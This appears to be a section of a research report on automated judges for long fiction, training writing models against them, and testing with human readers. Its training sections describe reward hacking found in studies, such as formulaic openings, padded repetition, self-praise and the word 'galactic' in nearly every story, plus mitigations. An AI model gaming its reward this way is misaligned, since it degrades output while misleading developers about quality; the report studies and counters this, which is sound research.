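*ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026) extended this work to 300 Chinese novels averaging 292,000 tokens. The ratings and reviews came from Douban, the largest Chinese book review site. The test set was 90 novels published in the previous two years.

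Their summaries kept more detail. A model summarised the book in segments, usually of up to 8,192 tokens, and compressed the results into a single summary of about 4,096 tokens. It also selected three excerpts, from the beginning, middle and end. The judge scored each aspect of the book, then gave an overall score weighted towards the aspects that matter most in the book's genre, such as world-building in science fiction.

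The researchers used the other 210 novels to train a judge called CLEM, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Individual reviews can be eccentric, so they had a language model summarize the strengths and weaknesses that several readers had mentioned, giving more weight to reviews with many votes. They built 12,000 training reviews from these shared opinions.

| Judge | What the judge received | Tau | Pairs in the right order |
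|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full material | 0.456 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Title and premise only | 0.209 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Full material | 0.417 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Title and premise only | 0.246 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full material | 0.248 | 62% |
| CLEM (Qwen3-8B after training) | Full material | 0.341 | 67% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's tau by 0.093, but with only 90 test books, chance can shift a single tau by roughly 0.14, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. GPT-5 did better than CLEM without any training on reviews, which suggests that choosing a stronger model may help more than training a small one. Models have improved since GPT-5, so a developer should repeat the test with current ones and not treat 73% as a limit.

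GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.401 on these novels but only 0.134 from summaries of the novels in LongStoryEval, so the choice of model doesn't explain everything. The better method probably accounts for part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues removed the instruction about genre, for example, GPT-5's tau fell from 0.456 to 0.403. The Chinese ratings may also be easier to predict.

A judge that is right 73% of the time provides about 0.16 bits of information per comparison, a third of the earlier estimate for a human reader. Even at $5 per comparison, each bit would cost only about $32. But a judge that overrates a certain kind of ending will probably do so in every novel, so more comparisons won't correct the error.

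The results for title and premise also suggest that the 73% is too optimistic for this purpose. GPT-5 got 60% of pairs right without any information about how the author had written the book. Two drafts from the same prompt have the same premise, so this part of its ability wouldn't help it choose between them.

### Whether the judges are judging the plot

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely GPT-5's score for each aspect correlated with the readers' overall ratings. Tau was 0.395 for language and 0.363 for themes, but only 0.159 for plot. Plot did matter to readers, since an estimate of their own opinions of it had a tau of 0.293 with the overall ratings. The researchers found that models, especially weaker ones, tended to summarise the plot instead of evaluating it.

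This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace full readings. A judge can assess language from three excerpts. If most of GPT-5's accuracy comes from qualities like language, it mainly detects local faults, even though its input covers the whole book. The aspect scores don't settle whether this is true, because GPT-5's overall score may reflect information about the plot that its plot score doesn't.

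### Judges of short stories

Comparisons are much easier to collect for short stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its comparisons from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and other users vote for the ones they like. It paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

Votes also depend on more than quality. A story posted early has more time to collect them, so the researchers used only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They required at least 10 votes for each story and a clear difference between the two vote counts. Longer stories won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Without the correction for length, a small judge learned to usually prefer the longer story, and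 its test accuracy stopped improving at about 70%.

The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. Trained judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

These figures look better than those for novels, but the test stories average 550 words and none is longer than 2,048 tokens. A 100,000-word novel is about 180 times as long as the average story. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. A judge can learn to recognise a good punchline in a story this short without learning anything about a clue that is resolved 30 chapters later.

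The trained judge was also much less accurate on text written by models. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the judge pick the best and the worst. They showed these pairs to 46 people, who preferred the one the judge had rated best only 56% of the time. The researchers present this as evidence that the judge works on new stories, but the best and worst of 64 stories should differ greatly in quality. The result is therefore weak, unless the people disagreed so much among themselves that no judge could have done well. On five other collections of writing, most of it produced by models, the judge's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was below 54% on four of them.

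A developer training a model to write novels would use the judge on the model's drafts. Readers' ratings of published books are a useful starting point, but the judge also needs to be tested on machine-written drafts.

### How judges handle longer machine-written stories

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, tested judges on stories closer to what such a developer needs. They collected 500 stories in English and Chinese, some written by people, some by models, and some that a model had rewritten from an outline of a human story. The English stories were 3,000 to 12,000 words long. Two trained readers rated each story from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the readers' ratings agreed well.

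Scores from the best judge overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated with readers' scores at 0.47 for English and 0.48 for Chinese. Judges did worse on plot, character and setting, where the best correlations were about 0.3. For these criteria, judges had to identify particular strengths and faults before giving a score. Asking for the score directly raised the best correlations to about 0.45.

The readers also marked well-written and badly written passages. In the model-written stories, the good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, and the later parts were often repetitive. The lasting first impressions that Yang and Jin found are therefore a bigger problem, because a judge that forms its opinion early would base it on the part that models write best.

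GPT-4o scored model-written stories higher than people did, and the gap was largest for its own stories. GLM-4, the other model that both wrote and judged stories, also scored model-written stories too high. A developer should therefore avoid using a judge from the same family as the policy, although a judge from another family may still share some of the policy's preferences.

*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows how far an automated score can be from the one readers would give. Models wrote chapters from synopses of chapters in popular Chinese web novels. An automated judge scored the results and compared them with its scores for 4,000 human-written web novels. The best model scored higher than 99.9% of the novels, and GPT-4o scored higher than 69%. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, readers gave GPT-4o's Chinese stories an average of 2.24 out of 5 for overall quality,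 compared with 4.03 for ordinary stories from a Chinese literary website.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The chapters in WebNovelBench were usually about 1,000 words, and the models' instructions listed the eight qualities that the judge would score, including rhetorical devices and sensory detail. A model can easily add more metaphors to a chapter that short.

Lin and colleagues checked their judge against a second automated judge, which ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.986, but two judges can agree because they have the same bias. They also had three people score single chapters by 15 of the models, and those rankings closely matched the judge's. This supports using the judge to rank models on single chapters, but not the claim that the best models write as well as the top web novelists, because the three people did not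 compare the models' chapters with human ones.

### Whether a model can follow the story

A judge can't evaluate a plot it hasn't followed. Fiction.liveBench tests how well models follow a plot, using 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share their work. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, answering the questions requires understanding what the characters think, tracking the order of events and inferring things the story only implies.

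Each story comes in several versions, ranging from little more than the key details to the full original. If a model answers correctly about the short version but not about the long one, the length must be causing the difficulty. Developers should run a test like this on any model meant to judge whole novels, at the lengths it will have to handle.

Good results at answering questions would still be only a minimum requirement, because a judge has to notice problems without being asked about them.

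*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on novels, asking them to summarize the plot, describe the state of the story's world and estimate how much time had passed. None of them did this reliably beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average novel in LongStoryEval. This fits Yang and Jin's poor results from one-pass judging, and it is a good reason to give a judge a summary. Newer models may need less compression. On ChangJuan, GPT-5 did about as well with the full set of segment summaries (0.467) as with the compressed version (0.456), while DeepSeek-Chat did much worse with the longer material.

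### Checks to run before using a judge

A judge trained on text about a famous novel may repeat the critics' opinion of it. As with next-chapter prediction, using recently published books reduces this risk. Yang and Jin also replaced the names of characters and places in one version of their test set. If accuracy falls when the names change, the judge was probably relying on memory. The test with only a title and premise is also useful, but its results are harder to interpret. A title can reveal that a book is a sequel, and a premise reveals its genre, so a judge may predict the rating without having seen the book. Yang and colleagues concluded that contamination was only a minor problem in their test.

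Ratings can also measure popularity. Most people who read the fifth book in a series liked the first four, so its rating may be high even if the book is weak. Comparing books within one genre, or by one author, reduces this bias and is closer to the task of choosing between two drafts. A developer could also pay for a small number of readings by people who didn't choose the book. A hundred readings would cost $24,000. If the judge agrees with Goodreads ratings but not with these readers, it has probably learned to predict popularity.

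Summaries need a separate check. In ChangJuan, three students examined summaries of ten popular books they had recently read and found that 94% of the sentences were accurate. At that rate, a 100-sentence summary would have about six wrong sentences, any of which could look like a plot hole. This check also doesn't measure omissions. A 4,096-token summary is about 1/71 the length of the collection's average novel, so it must leave out nearly everything. A developer could list facts that later chapters depend on, such as Anna's illiteracy, and count how many appear in the summary. If few do, improving the judge won't help until the summaries improve.

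A developer can test a judge for bias at little cost. When a judge compares two novels, it should give the same verdict if their order is reversed. Fein and colleagues showed their prompted judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. To test for a preference for length, a developer can add a few chapters that repeat earlier events. The score should fall, or at least not rise. Scoring the same book several times also shows how much of the difference between two drafts' scores is noise.

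Planted contradictions test whether the judge notices global faults. A developer could take 100 sound novels and make two copies of each, one with a new sentence that contradicts a later scene and one with a sentence of similar length in the same place that contradicts nothing. Repeating this with the sentence 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words before the scene would show how accuracy changes with distance. At each distance, a judge that can't detect the contradictions would prefer the copy without the contradiction in about 50 of the 100 pairs, and a result above 60 would be hard to explain by chance.

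The judge in the NSTAgent study found every planted contradiction, but it had been told to look for errors. A judge of overall quality may overlook the same contradictions or give them too little weight. The contradictions should also vary in importance, since most readers would forgive a change in the colour of a minor character's coat more easily than a contradiction about whether Anna can read, if the whole plot depended on her being unable to.

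To test whether the judge can recognise an unearned ending, a developer could take a good mystery and remove the clues from the early chapters while leaving the last chapter unchanged. For example, a dinner party scene might stay, but the murderer would no longer be among the guests. A judge that scores both versions equally is rating how well the final chapter reads, not whether the book has prepared for it. A few people should also read each version in full, because removing the clues may damage the scenes that contained them.

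## Training against an automated judge

A developer with an automated judge can run reinforcement learning without waiting for people to read the model's output. Researchers have tried this on texts much shorter than a novel, with some success and some revealing failures.

### Rewards for length, quality and format

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They used real requests that people had sent to chatbots, which another model filtered to keep those that called for long texts.

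Each text received three rewards. For length, a language model estimated a suitable range for the request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range got a reward of 1. A shorter text got its length divided by the minimum, so 1,350 words got 0.5, and the reward also fell gradually for texts above the range. For quality, the researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between pieces of writing, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The format reward required one planning section followed by one finished text, and it penalised repetition because the model being trained could otherwise have reached the target length by writing almost the same paragraph several times.

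The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of texts for each request and compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Wu, Bai and colleagues calculated an advantage for each of the three rewards and averaged them, so that a reward with a wide range of values could not dominate the others. Suppose a story has advantages of 0.9 for length, −0.3 for quality and 0 for format. The average is 0.2, so training makes the story more likely even though its writing was worse than the group's average. GRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but the researchers removed the penalty for cumulative drift from the starting model (β = 0).

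### What planning and further pretraining added

One version of the training prompted the model to write the text immediately. Another prompted it to plan first by working out the structure, considering the audience and tone, questioning anything unclear in the request, and reviewing the work before presenting it. The planning version scored close to zero for quality at first but later overtook the other.

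A third version also planned, but its base model had first been pretrained further on 30 billion tokens of text, mostly books. Chinese novels made up 40% of this text, and English fiction and non-fiction made up 30%.

The table shows the results on two automated tests. Arena-Write compares a model's answers to 100 requests with those of six other models and converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. WritingBench scores texts from 1 to 10.

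| Version | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 668 | 8.04 |
| Planning | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| Planning and further pretraining | 1,447 | 8.69 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 226-point gap between the last two versions means the better one would win about 79% of direct comparisons. Both versions had the same three rewards, so the feedback was not the only thing limiting the weaker one. A developer could get better writing with the same judge by starting with a better model. However, about 1% of the extra pretraining text was planning samples from the second version rather than books, and these samples may explain part of the gain.

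When the researchers instead trained both base models to imitate demonstrations of long texts, the further pretraining raised the Arena-Write rating only from 964 to 971.

The Arena-Write ratings may be too favourable, because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model on which the researchers had built their quality reward. But GPT-4.1, from another company, also preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six leading models, with win rates above 62%. Three people with undergraduate degrees also preferred it to two of those models, though they called more ties, which lowered its win rate slightly. The evidence is weaker for fiction than for other writing. Literature and art was the only one of WritingBench's six subject areas in which LongWriter-Zero scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, with 8.4 against 8.6.

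### Judges trained on stories

A reward model for writing in general may judge fiction poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 human-checked preferences between pieces of creative writing. The pieces compared were similar in length, and all were grammatical and factually accurate. Standard reward models did little better than guessing. Generative judges, which write out their verdicts as text, did better, but their accuracy varied greatly between genres.

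*StoryAlign* provides a test with 1,133 premises, each with four stories that average about 3,000 words. The judge has to pick the best of the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For 509 premises, a person wrote the best story and models wrote the other three. For 394, language models voted on four machine-written stories and people checked the ranking. For the remaining 230, the models disagreed too much, so people ranked the stories themselves.

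GPT-4o was the best existing judge, with 66.3% accuracy. Some reward models did worse than guessing, and the existing judges were generally less accurate when a person had written the best story. Training a policy on such a judge would do little to make it write more like a human author.

The same researchers trained their own judge, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and its best version reached 75.0% accuracy. They used readership figures from the Chinese site Douban to choose the better story in about 6,000 pairs. About 30,000 pairs matched a human-written story with a worse version rewritten by a model. In another 10,000, two models continued a story, but only one could see the author's own continuation. Other language models chose the better story in much of the rest. The researchers' first judge, trained to treat human-written stories as better than machine-written ones,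 was right less than 30% of the time, probably because it had learned to recognise surface differences in style.

StoryReward was used to choose between drafts, but not to train a writing model. A model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward's choice ranked below another reward model's choice in fewer than 30% of cases.

*Rewarding Creativity* then trained a writing model. The paper's judge reads character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional effect, then chooses one. Professional screenwriters supplied more than 4,000 verdicts but no reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini reached the screenwriter's verdict regardless of which continuation came first. The judge learned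 to imitate these analyses, then improved through reinforcement learning on the remaining verdicts and on pairs where several leading models agreed.

The judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

People then compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer's stories to those the model wrote before reinforcement learning by 72% to 18%, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 59% to 25%. The comparison with Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the writer also had extra pretraining on stories. In a fairer comparison, the writer trained on the analytical judge won 63% of the time against one trained by the same method on the conventional reward model. This is good evidence that training against an automated judge can produce fiction people like better,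 at least in short pieces.

The writer's training examples were excerpts of up to 2,000 characters, a few pages at most. A 100,000-word novel is about 33 times as long as the average story in StoryAlign's test, and the average novel in Yang and Jin's collection is almost nine times as long as LongWriter-Zero's limit. None of these judges had to catch contradictions between distant chapters, such as Anna being unable to read in chapter 3 but reading in chapter 30 with no explanation.

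### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

A judge's score reflects both the quality of a text and the judge's errors. If a developer selects for high scores, the selected texts will tend to be good, but the judge will also tend to overrate them.

In ChangJuan, the study of Chinese novels, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.665 with readers' average ratings. Suppose that the same correlation holds between a judge's scores and the true quality of a model's drafts, and that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). The expected quality of a draft is then

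expected quality = 0.665 × score

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The best of 16 random scores is about 1.77 standard deviations above average, so the chosen draft's expected quality is 0.665 × 1.77, or about 1.17. The remaining 0.6 is error.

Suppose an automated judge scores 16 draft novels and picks the highest, and that both its scores and readers' ratings average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The winning draft would score about 6.8, but a reader would probably give it 6.2. That is still a large improvement over the average draft, and no one has to read all 16 novels, which would take 192 hours and cost $3,840 at $20 an hour.

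Generating more drafts increases both the improvement and the overestimate. The table also shows what happens if the correlation is only 0.3.

| Drafts | Gain in score | Gain in quality, correlation 0.665 | Gain in quality, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.16 | 0.97 |

### Why one model's drafts are harder to rank

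The correlation of 0.665 comes from novels by different authors on different subjects, and some are much better than others. Drafts by one model from one prompt differ less in quality, but the judge's errors may be just as large.

If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.665 means that the errors have 1.26 times the variance of quality. Suppose the drafts vary half as much in quality as published novels do, measured by standard deviation. The variance of their quality is then a quarter as large, and the correlation falls to

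√(0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1.26)) ≈ 0.41

Choosing the best of 16 drafts now improves quality by 0.72 of the drafts' own standard deviation, which is only 0.36 on the scale of published novels. The gain was 1.17 with the original correlation and range.

The correlation can be even lower. When Fein and colleagues used their trained judge to pick the best and worst of 64 machine-written stories, people preferred the one it rated best only 56% of the time. Under the same assumptions, and if readers judged quality perfectly, that result would imply a correlation of about 0.05. The true figure is probably higher, because readers' tastes differ and their choices are noisy.

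### How training can break the link

Unlike choosing between drafts, training can make the policy write something new. Suppose a judge adds one standard deviation to the score of any novel that opens early in the morning, and 1% of the policy's drafts do so. A test on the policy's drafts would hardly detect the bias because it affects so few of them. But the affected drafts win more often than they should, so training makes such openings more common. Once every novel opens early in the morning, the average score has risen by about one standard deviation, even though the books are no better.

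If the feature makes a book worse, quality falls while the score rises. The original correlation doesn't show this, because it was measured on drafts the policy wrote before training. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces results from an earlier experiment on this kind of overoptimisation. In every setting, scores from the reward model used in training diverged from those of a separate reference model.

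### Padding, stock phrases and sameness

LongWriter-Zero sometimes used formulaic openings such as "Early morning...", because its quality reward model scored them well. It also added sophisticated-sounding words where they weren't needed. It sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with slight changes, despite the penalty for repetition. Wu, Bai and colleagues reduced these problems with stricter checks but could not eliminate them.

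*Writing-Zero* (2025) measured padding in more detail. A model trained with a conventional reward model often followed its writing with explanations or praise of it. Its responses averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of this extra material. With a judge that compared texts instead of scoring each separately, responses averaged 1,292, including 58 of extra material.

A policy can also get worse at whatever the judge doesn't measure. In *RLMR* (2025), training only on a reward for writing quality produced the highest scores for quality but made the model worse at following instructions. For a novel, the unmeasured quality could easily be consistency between chapters.

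In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short stories for 200 steps, using one of Fein and colleagues' trained judges to provide the reward. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

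A person who read one of those stories might not object to the word. Sameness only shows across a collection, so even someone who reads a whole novel can miss it. It is often easy to find by comparing many novels. A person can read the opening lines of 100 generated novels in a few minutes, and software can count repeated phrases across the full texts.

### Why a more accurate judge may train a worse writer

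Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of texts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether this method picks the best judge for training. The models being trained wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. Some judges reasoned before answering, while others gave only a verdict. A larger judge, which had agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of test pairs, rated the results.

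The judges that reasoned were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, but the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among versions of one judge saved at different points in its own training, the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the version with 82.3%.

These ratings came from an automated judge, not people. That judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the verdict-only side in just 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated version began with the same line, a serious fault that the high ratings did not reflect.

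In *Rewarding Creativity*, training against the judge that wrote an analysis produced the better writer, which seems to conflict with these results. But that study compared this judge with a conventional reward model that was much less accurate, and people evaluated the stories. A developer should therefore test candidate judges by training a small policy with each and having people compare the output. People can compare short stories in an afternoon, though the best judge of short stories may not be the best judge of novels.

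Policies trained against larger judges were generally better, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. When the judge gave only a verdict, increasing the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped about as much as increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion, so both the feedback and the policy's own ability limited the results.

### Reducing overoptimisation

The standard safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of this penalty, from β = 0.1 down to 0.002. According to the larger judge, the weakest penalty produced the best stories, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. In these short runs, a strong penalty mainly prevented the policy from learning. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on training reward models, criticizes such limits in general for the same reason. But a weak penalty can be risky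 in a longer run, and Gurung and Lapata's plans drifted into general advice when β was close to zero.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If four judges each have a correlation of 0.665 with quality and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of 0.87, and using it to choose the best of 16 drafts improves quality by 1.54, compared with 1.17 for a single judge. But judges trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same model, will share many errors, and averaging can't remove those. *PIRA* says that combining reward models gives only partial protection, and the evidence it cites isn't specific to fiction. Developers can also use disagreement between judges to decide which drafts a person should read.

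Baldo and colleagues added a second kind of judge that looks for the policy's tricks. Every five steps, a language model examined 32 of the policy's outputs and their scores and described any suspicious pattern that the reward model seemed to favour. Another model then checked every new output for the patterns on the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of patterns found

With these penalties, the benchmark result peaked at 62.1 and was still 60.5 after 200 steps, compared with 54.8 without them. Retraining the reward model on the patterns did not prevent the problem. The benchmark doesn't show whether people would like the stories better. A developer could use the same method on novels, but the model would need to see several whole books at once, or summaries of them, to detect that they all had the same plot.

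Collecting new human judgements during training, as OpenAI did throughout its project on book summaries, addresses the cause more directly. The survey recommends this because it uses a limited budget more efficiently than relying on a fixed set of preferences. Neither source tested this on fiction. Because novels are slow and expensive to compare, a developer should choose pairs on which the judges disagree, or drafts whose scores have risen suddenly, for human review.

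The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a policy's rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge that reasoned peaked at around step 130, much earlier than smaller policies. A stopping point that worked for one model therefore may not suit a larger one.

Stopping at the peak also requires a separate measure of quality, because the training judge's scores may still be rising at that point. A second automated judge can check every version of the policy, and people can read novels from the few versions that matter most. Training can continue while they read, as long as the developer saves earlier versions and can return to one that readers prefer.

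## Testing the trained model with people who read the whole book

After training raises an automated judge's scores, a developer still needs people to read finished novels to find out whether the books have improved. Each reading costs as much as it would have during training, but a test needs far fewer readings. The number depends mostly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect.

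### How many readings a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a newly trained model writes better novels than the previous version. Each person reads one novel and rates it from 1 to 7. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer wants to detect a difference of half a point. The number of readings needed for each model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 141

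The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between two equally good models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real half-point difference. The two groups together need 282 readings. At 12 hours per reading and $20 an hour, that takes about 3,400 hours and costs about $68,000. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take four times as many readings.

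It is cheaper to have each person read one novel by each model, because comparing a person's two ratings cancels out most of the difference between generous and strict readers. The number of readers is then

141 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two ratings that a person gives. If r is 0.5, the test needs 71 people and 142 readings, half the original cost. If r is 0, pairing saves nothing. Half the readers should start with the new model's novel, in case people are more tired or more demanding by the second book.

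Readers should rate both novels and also choose between them. If r is 0.5, a test that recorded only the choices would need about 113 readers instead of 71, because a choice doesn't show how much better the reader thought one novel was.

A developer with $9,600 can buy 40 readings. If 20 people each read a pair of novels, one from each model, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.94 points, so it suits models that are likely to differ greatly in quality. It can also reveal common faults. If one in five of a model's novels has an unearned ending, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 novels will have that fault, though the reader still has to recognise it.

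### Why many readers of one book don't replace many books

These calculations assume that each reader gets a different novel. Giving 141 people the same novel would be simpler, but the test would then compare two books instead of two models, and either book may be unusually good for the model that wrote it.

Suppose a third of the variance in ratings comes from differences between novels by the same model, and the rest comes from differences between readers. The total variance is 1.5², or 2.25, so the variance of a model's average rating is

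0.75 ÷ number of books + 1.5 ÷ number of readings

Having more people read the same book reduces only the second term. The table shows the chance of detecting a half-point difference with about 141 readings per model in separate groups, if the analysis accounts for differences between books.

| Books by each model | Readers of each book | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | 1 | 80% |
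| 47 | 3 | 58% |
| 14 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 141 | 7% |

An analysis that ignores differences between books is misleading. With one book by each model, it would show a significant difference between the models more than 80% of the time even if they were equally good, because readers would agree that one of the two books was better.

Generating a novel costs very little compared with having someone read it, so developers comparing models have little reason to give the same novel to more than one reader. Giving a few novels to three readers each is still worthwhile, because it measures how much readers disagree. Developers should also choose the premises in advance and use the first novel each model writes from each premise. If someone picked the best of several drafts by hand, the results would partly reflect that person's judgment.

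### Choosing the readers

People who regularly read a genre are the best judges of whether a novel in it works. Someone who reads 50 romances a year knows which plot turns are stale, while someone who dislikes romance may mark down a good one. Experienced writers are more useful for explaining what went wrong. Subbiah and colleagues found nine writers for their study of story summaries through mailing lists for creative writing programmes, social media posts and direct emails, and checked their education or portfolios. They accepted at most five stories from each writer so that no one would dominate the data. A test of novels needs a similar limit on how many books one person rates.

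Readers' beliefs about the author also affect their ratings. In experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, people enjoyed identical writing less when they believed AI was involved. The researchers tried presenting the work as a collaboration and making the AI seem more human, but nothing reliably reduced the bias.

A tester should tell all readers the same thing, for example that either a person or a machine may have written the book. At the end, readers can say which they suspected and when. Suspicion distorts the comparison less when both novels come from models, since it may lower both ratings, but if one model's style is easier to recognise, its rating will probably fall further.

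### What to ask during and after the reading

Every five chapters, readers can answer a few questions in only a minute or two. They can rate how much they want to continue, predict what will happen next, and name a question they are waiting for the book to answer. Readers' predictions are related to whether they keep reading. *Modeling Story Expectations* (Fong, Gui and Yang, 2026) found in a survey that people who expected more intense emotion in the next chapter were more interested in continuing and more likely to read it.

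Readers' predictions also help test whether an ending has the surprise and inevitability that Elkins describes. Before the last chapters of a mystery, readers can name their suspect. After finishing, they can list the earlier scenes that set up the answer. If a reader suspected the wrong person but can then point to a scene that set up the answer, such as a dull dinner party, the surprise was fair. If most readers can't name any such scene, the book probably didn't prepare them for the ending.

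Interrupting readers with questions can change how they read. Someone who has to report contradictions after every chapter will start reading like a proofreader. Questions about errors should wait until the end, and half the readers could read without interruptions to show whether the questions affect the ratings.

Readers should give their overall rating before they look for specific faults. Subbiah and colleagues had writers rate each summary before marking its errors, so that ratings from writers who skipped the marking would be comparable with the rest. The ratings and the marks measured partly different things, since summaries with the top score for analysis still contained an average of 1.2 analysis errors. Likewise, a reader may love a novel that contains a contradiction. After the rating, the tester can show readers any conflicting passages that software has found, such as the scenes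 with Anna's letter and her diary, and ask whether they noticed the conflict and whether it mattered to them.

### Readers who skim, use a chatbot or give up

Someone who reads 100,000 words in 12 hours is reading about 140 words a minute. A reading app can record the time spent on each chapter, and someone who gets through 2,500 words in 3 minutes is almost certainly skimming. But a normal time shows only that the page was open. Factual questions about the book help, but a person can get the answers and a plausible review by giving the novel to a chatbot.

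A short recorded conversation about the book is harder to fake. The interviewer, who should not know which model wrote the book, can ask when the reader changed their mind about a character and then follow up on the answer. A ten-minute conversation adds just over 1% to the time needed for a 12-hour reading. The tester also has to decide what counts as a failed check before seeing any ratings, or they will be tempted to throw out the unfavourable ones.

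How testers pay readers matters as much as how they check on them. If testers pay only for finishing the book, a bored reader has a reason to pretend to have finished. Paying for the time readers actually spend reading removes that reason, so giving up becomes a useful result.

Leaving out readers who gave up can reverse a test's result. Suppose 100 people start novels by each of two models. Ninety finish model A's novels and rate them 5.0 on average. Only the 50 who like that sort of book finish model B's, and they rate them 5.4 on average. Model B scores higher among people who finished. But if everyone who gave up gives a rating of 2.5 when they stop, the averages for all readers are 4.75 for A and 3.95 for B.

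When a reader stops before the end, the tester should record the chapter where they stopped and ask for a rating and a reason. The tester can replace a reader who stopped because of illness, since the illness is unrelated to the novel. In a paired test, if a reader abandons one novel out of boredom and finishes the other, the tester can count the finished novel as the winner.

Pay also keeps people reading books they would normally put down. Abel and Johnson measured how much people wanted to continue an AI-generated story by asking them, halfway through, how much of their pay they would give up to read the rest and how much routine transcription they would do for it. A tester could make a similar offer three-quarters of the way through a novel. To avoid losing too many full readings, the tester could tell readers that the offer will be binding for only a few of them, chosen at random.

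### Getting several answers from one reading

Subbiah and colleagues took 60 to 90 minutes to read one story and review its summaries, while the writers, who were judging summaries of their own stories, took 5 to 10 minutes. The writers also noticed things that an outsider could easily miss. For example, one writer meant a line about the cold to imply that the narrator had died on a summit, but a summary claimed the narrator had decided to stay there.

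For each story, the writers usually rated three summaries on four qualities and ranked them, so one person who knew the story provided 12 ratings and three comparisons. OpenAI's labellers had saved time in a similar way in 2021 by reading a passage once and then making several comparisons of summaries.

A generated novel has no author who already knows it well, so someone has to read it before answering questions about it. After that, each further question takes little time. A person who has just finished the novel about Anna can say within minutes whether the summary used by an automated judge omits her illiteracy, or whether a rewritten diary scene fixes the contradiction. Ten such questions at 10 minutes each would add only 14% to the reading time. If the developer uses the answers to improve the automated judge, though, testing that judge requires readings that weren't used to improve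 it.

Several versions of a novel can also share an opening, so that a reader only has to read it once. In *How Creative is AI writing*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank alternative endings to 25 Japanese stories. A person had written the first half of every story, and the endings included the original and ones generated by AI. With a 40-chapter novel, someone could spend 9 hours reading the first 30 chapters and 3 hours reading each of four versions of the last ten. That is 21 hours for six pairwise comparisons, or 3.5 hours each, compared with 24 hours to read two separate novels of that length.

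A reader who has finished one version of a mystery knows who the murderer might be in the others. Researchers can test surprise only with the first ending each person reads, so different readers should start with different versions. Comparing versions that share an opening also can't show whether a model writes good openings.

### What readers have found in AI-written novels

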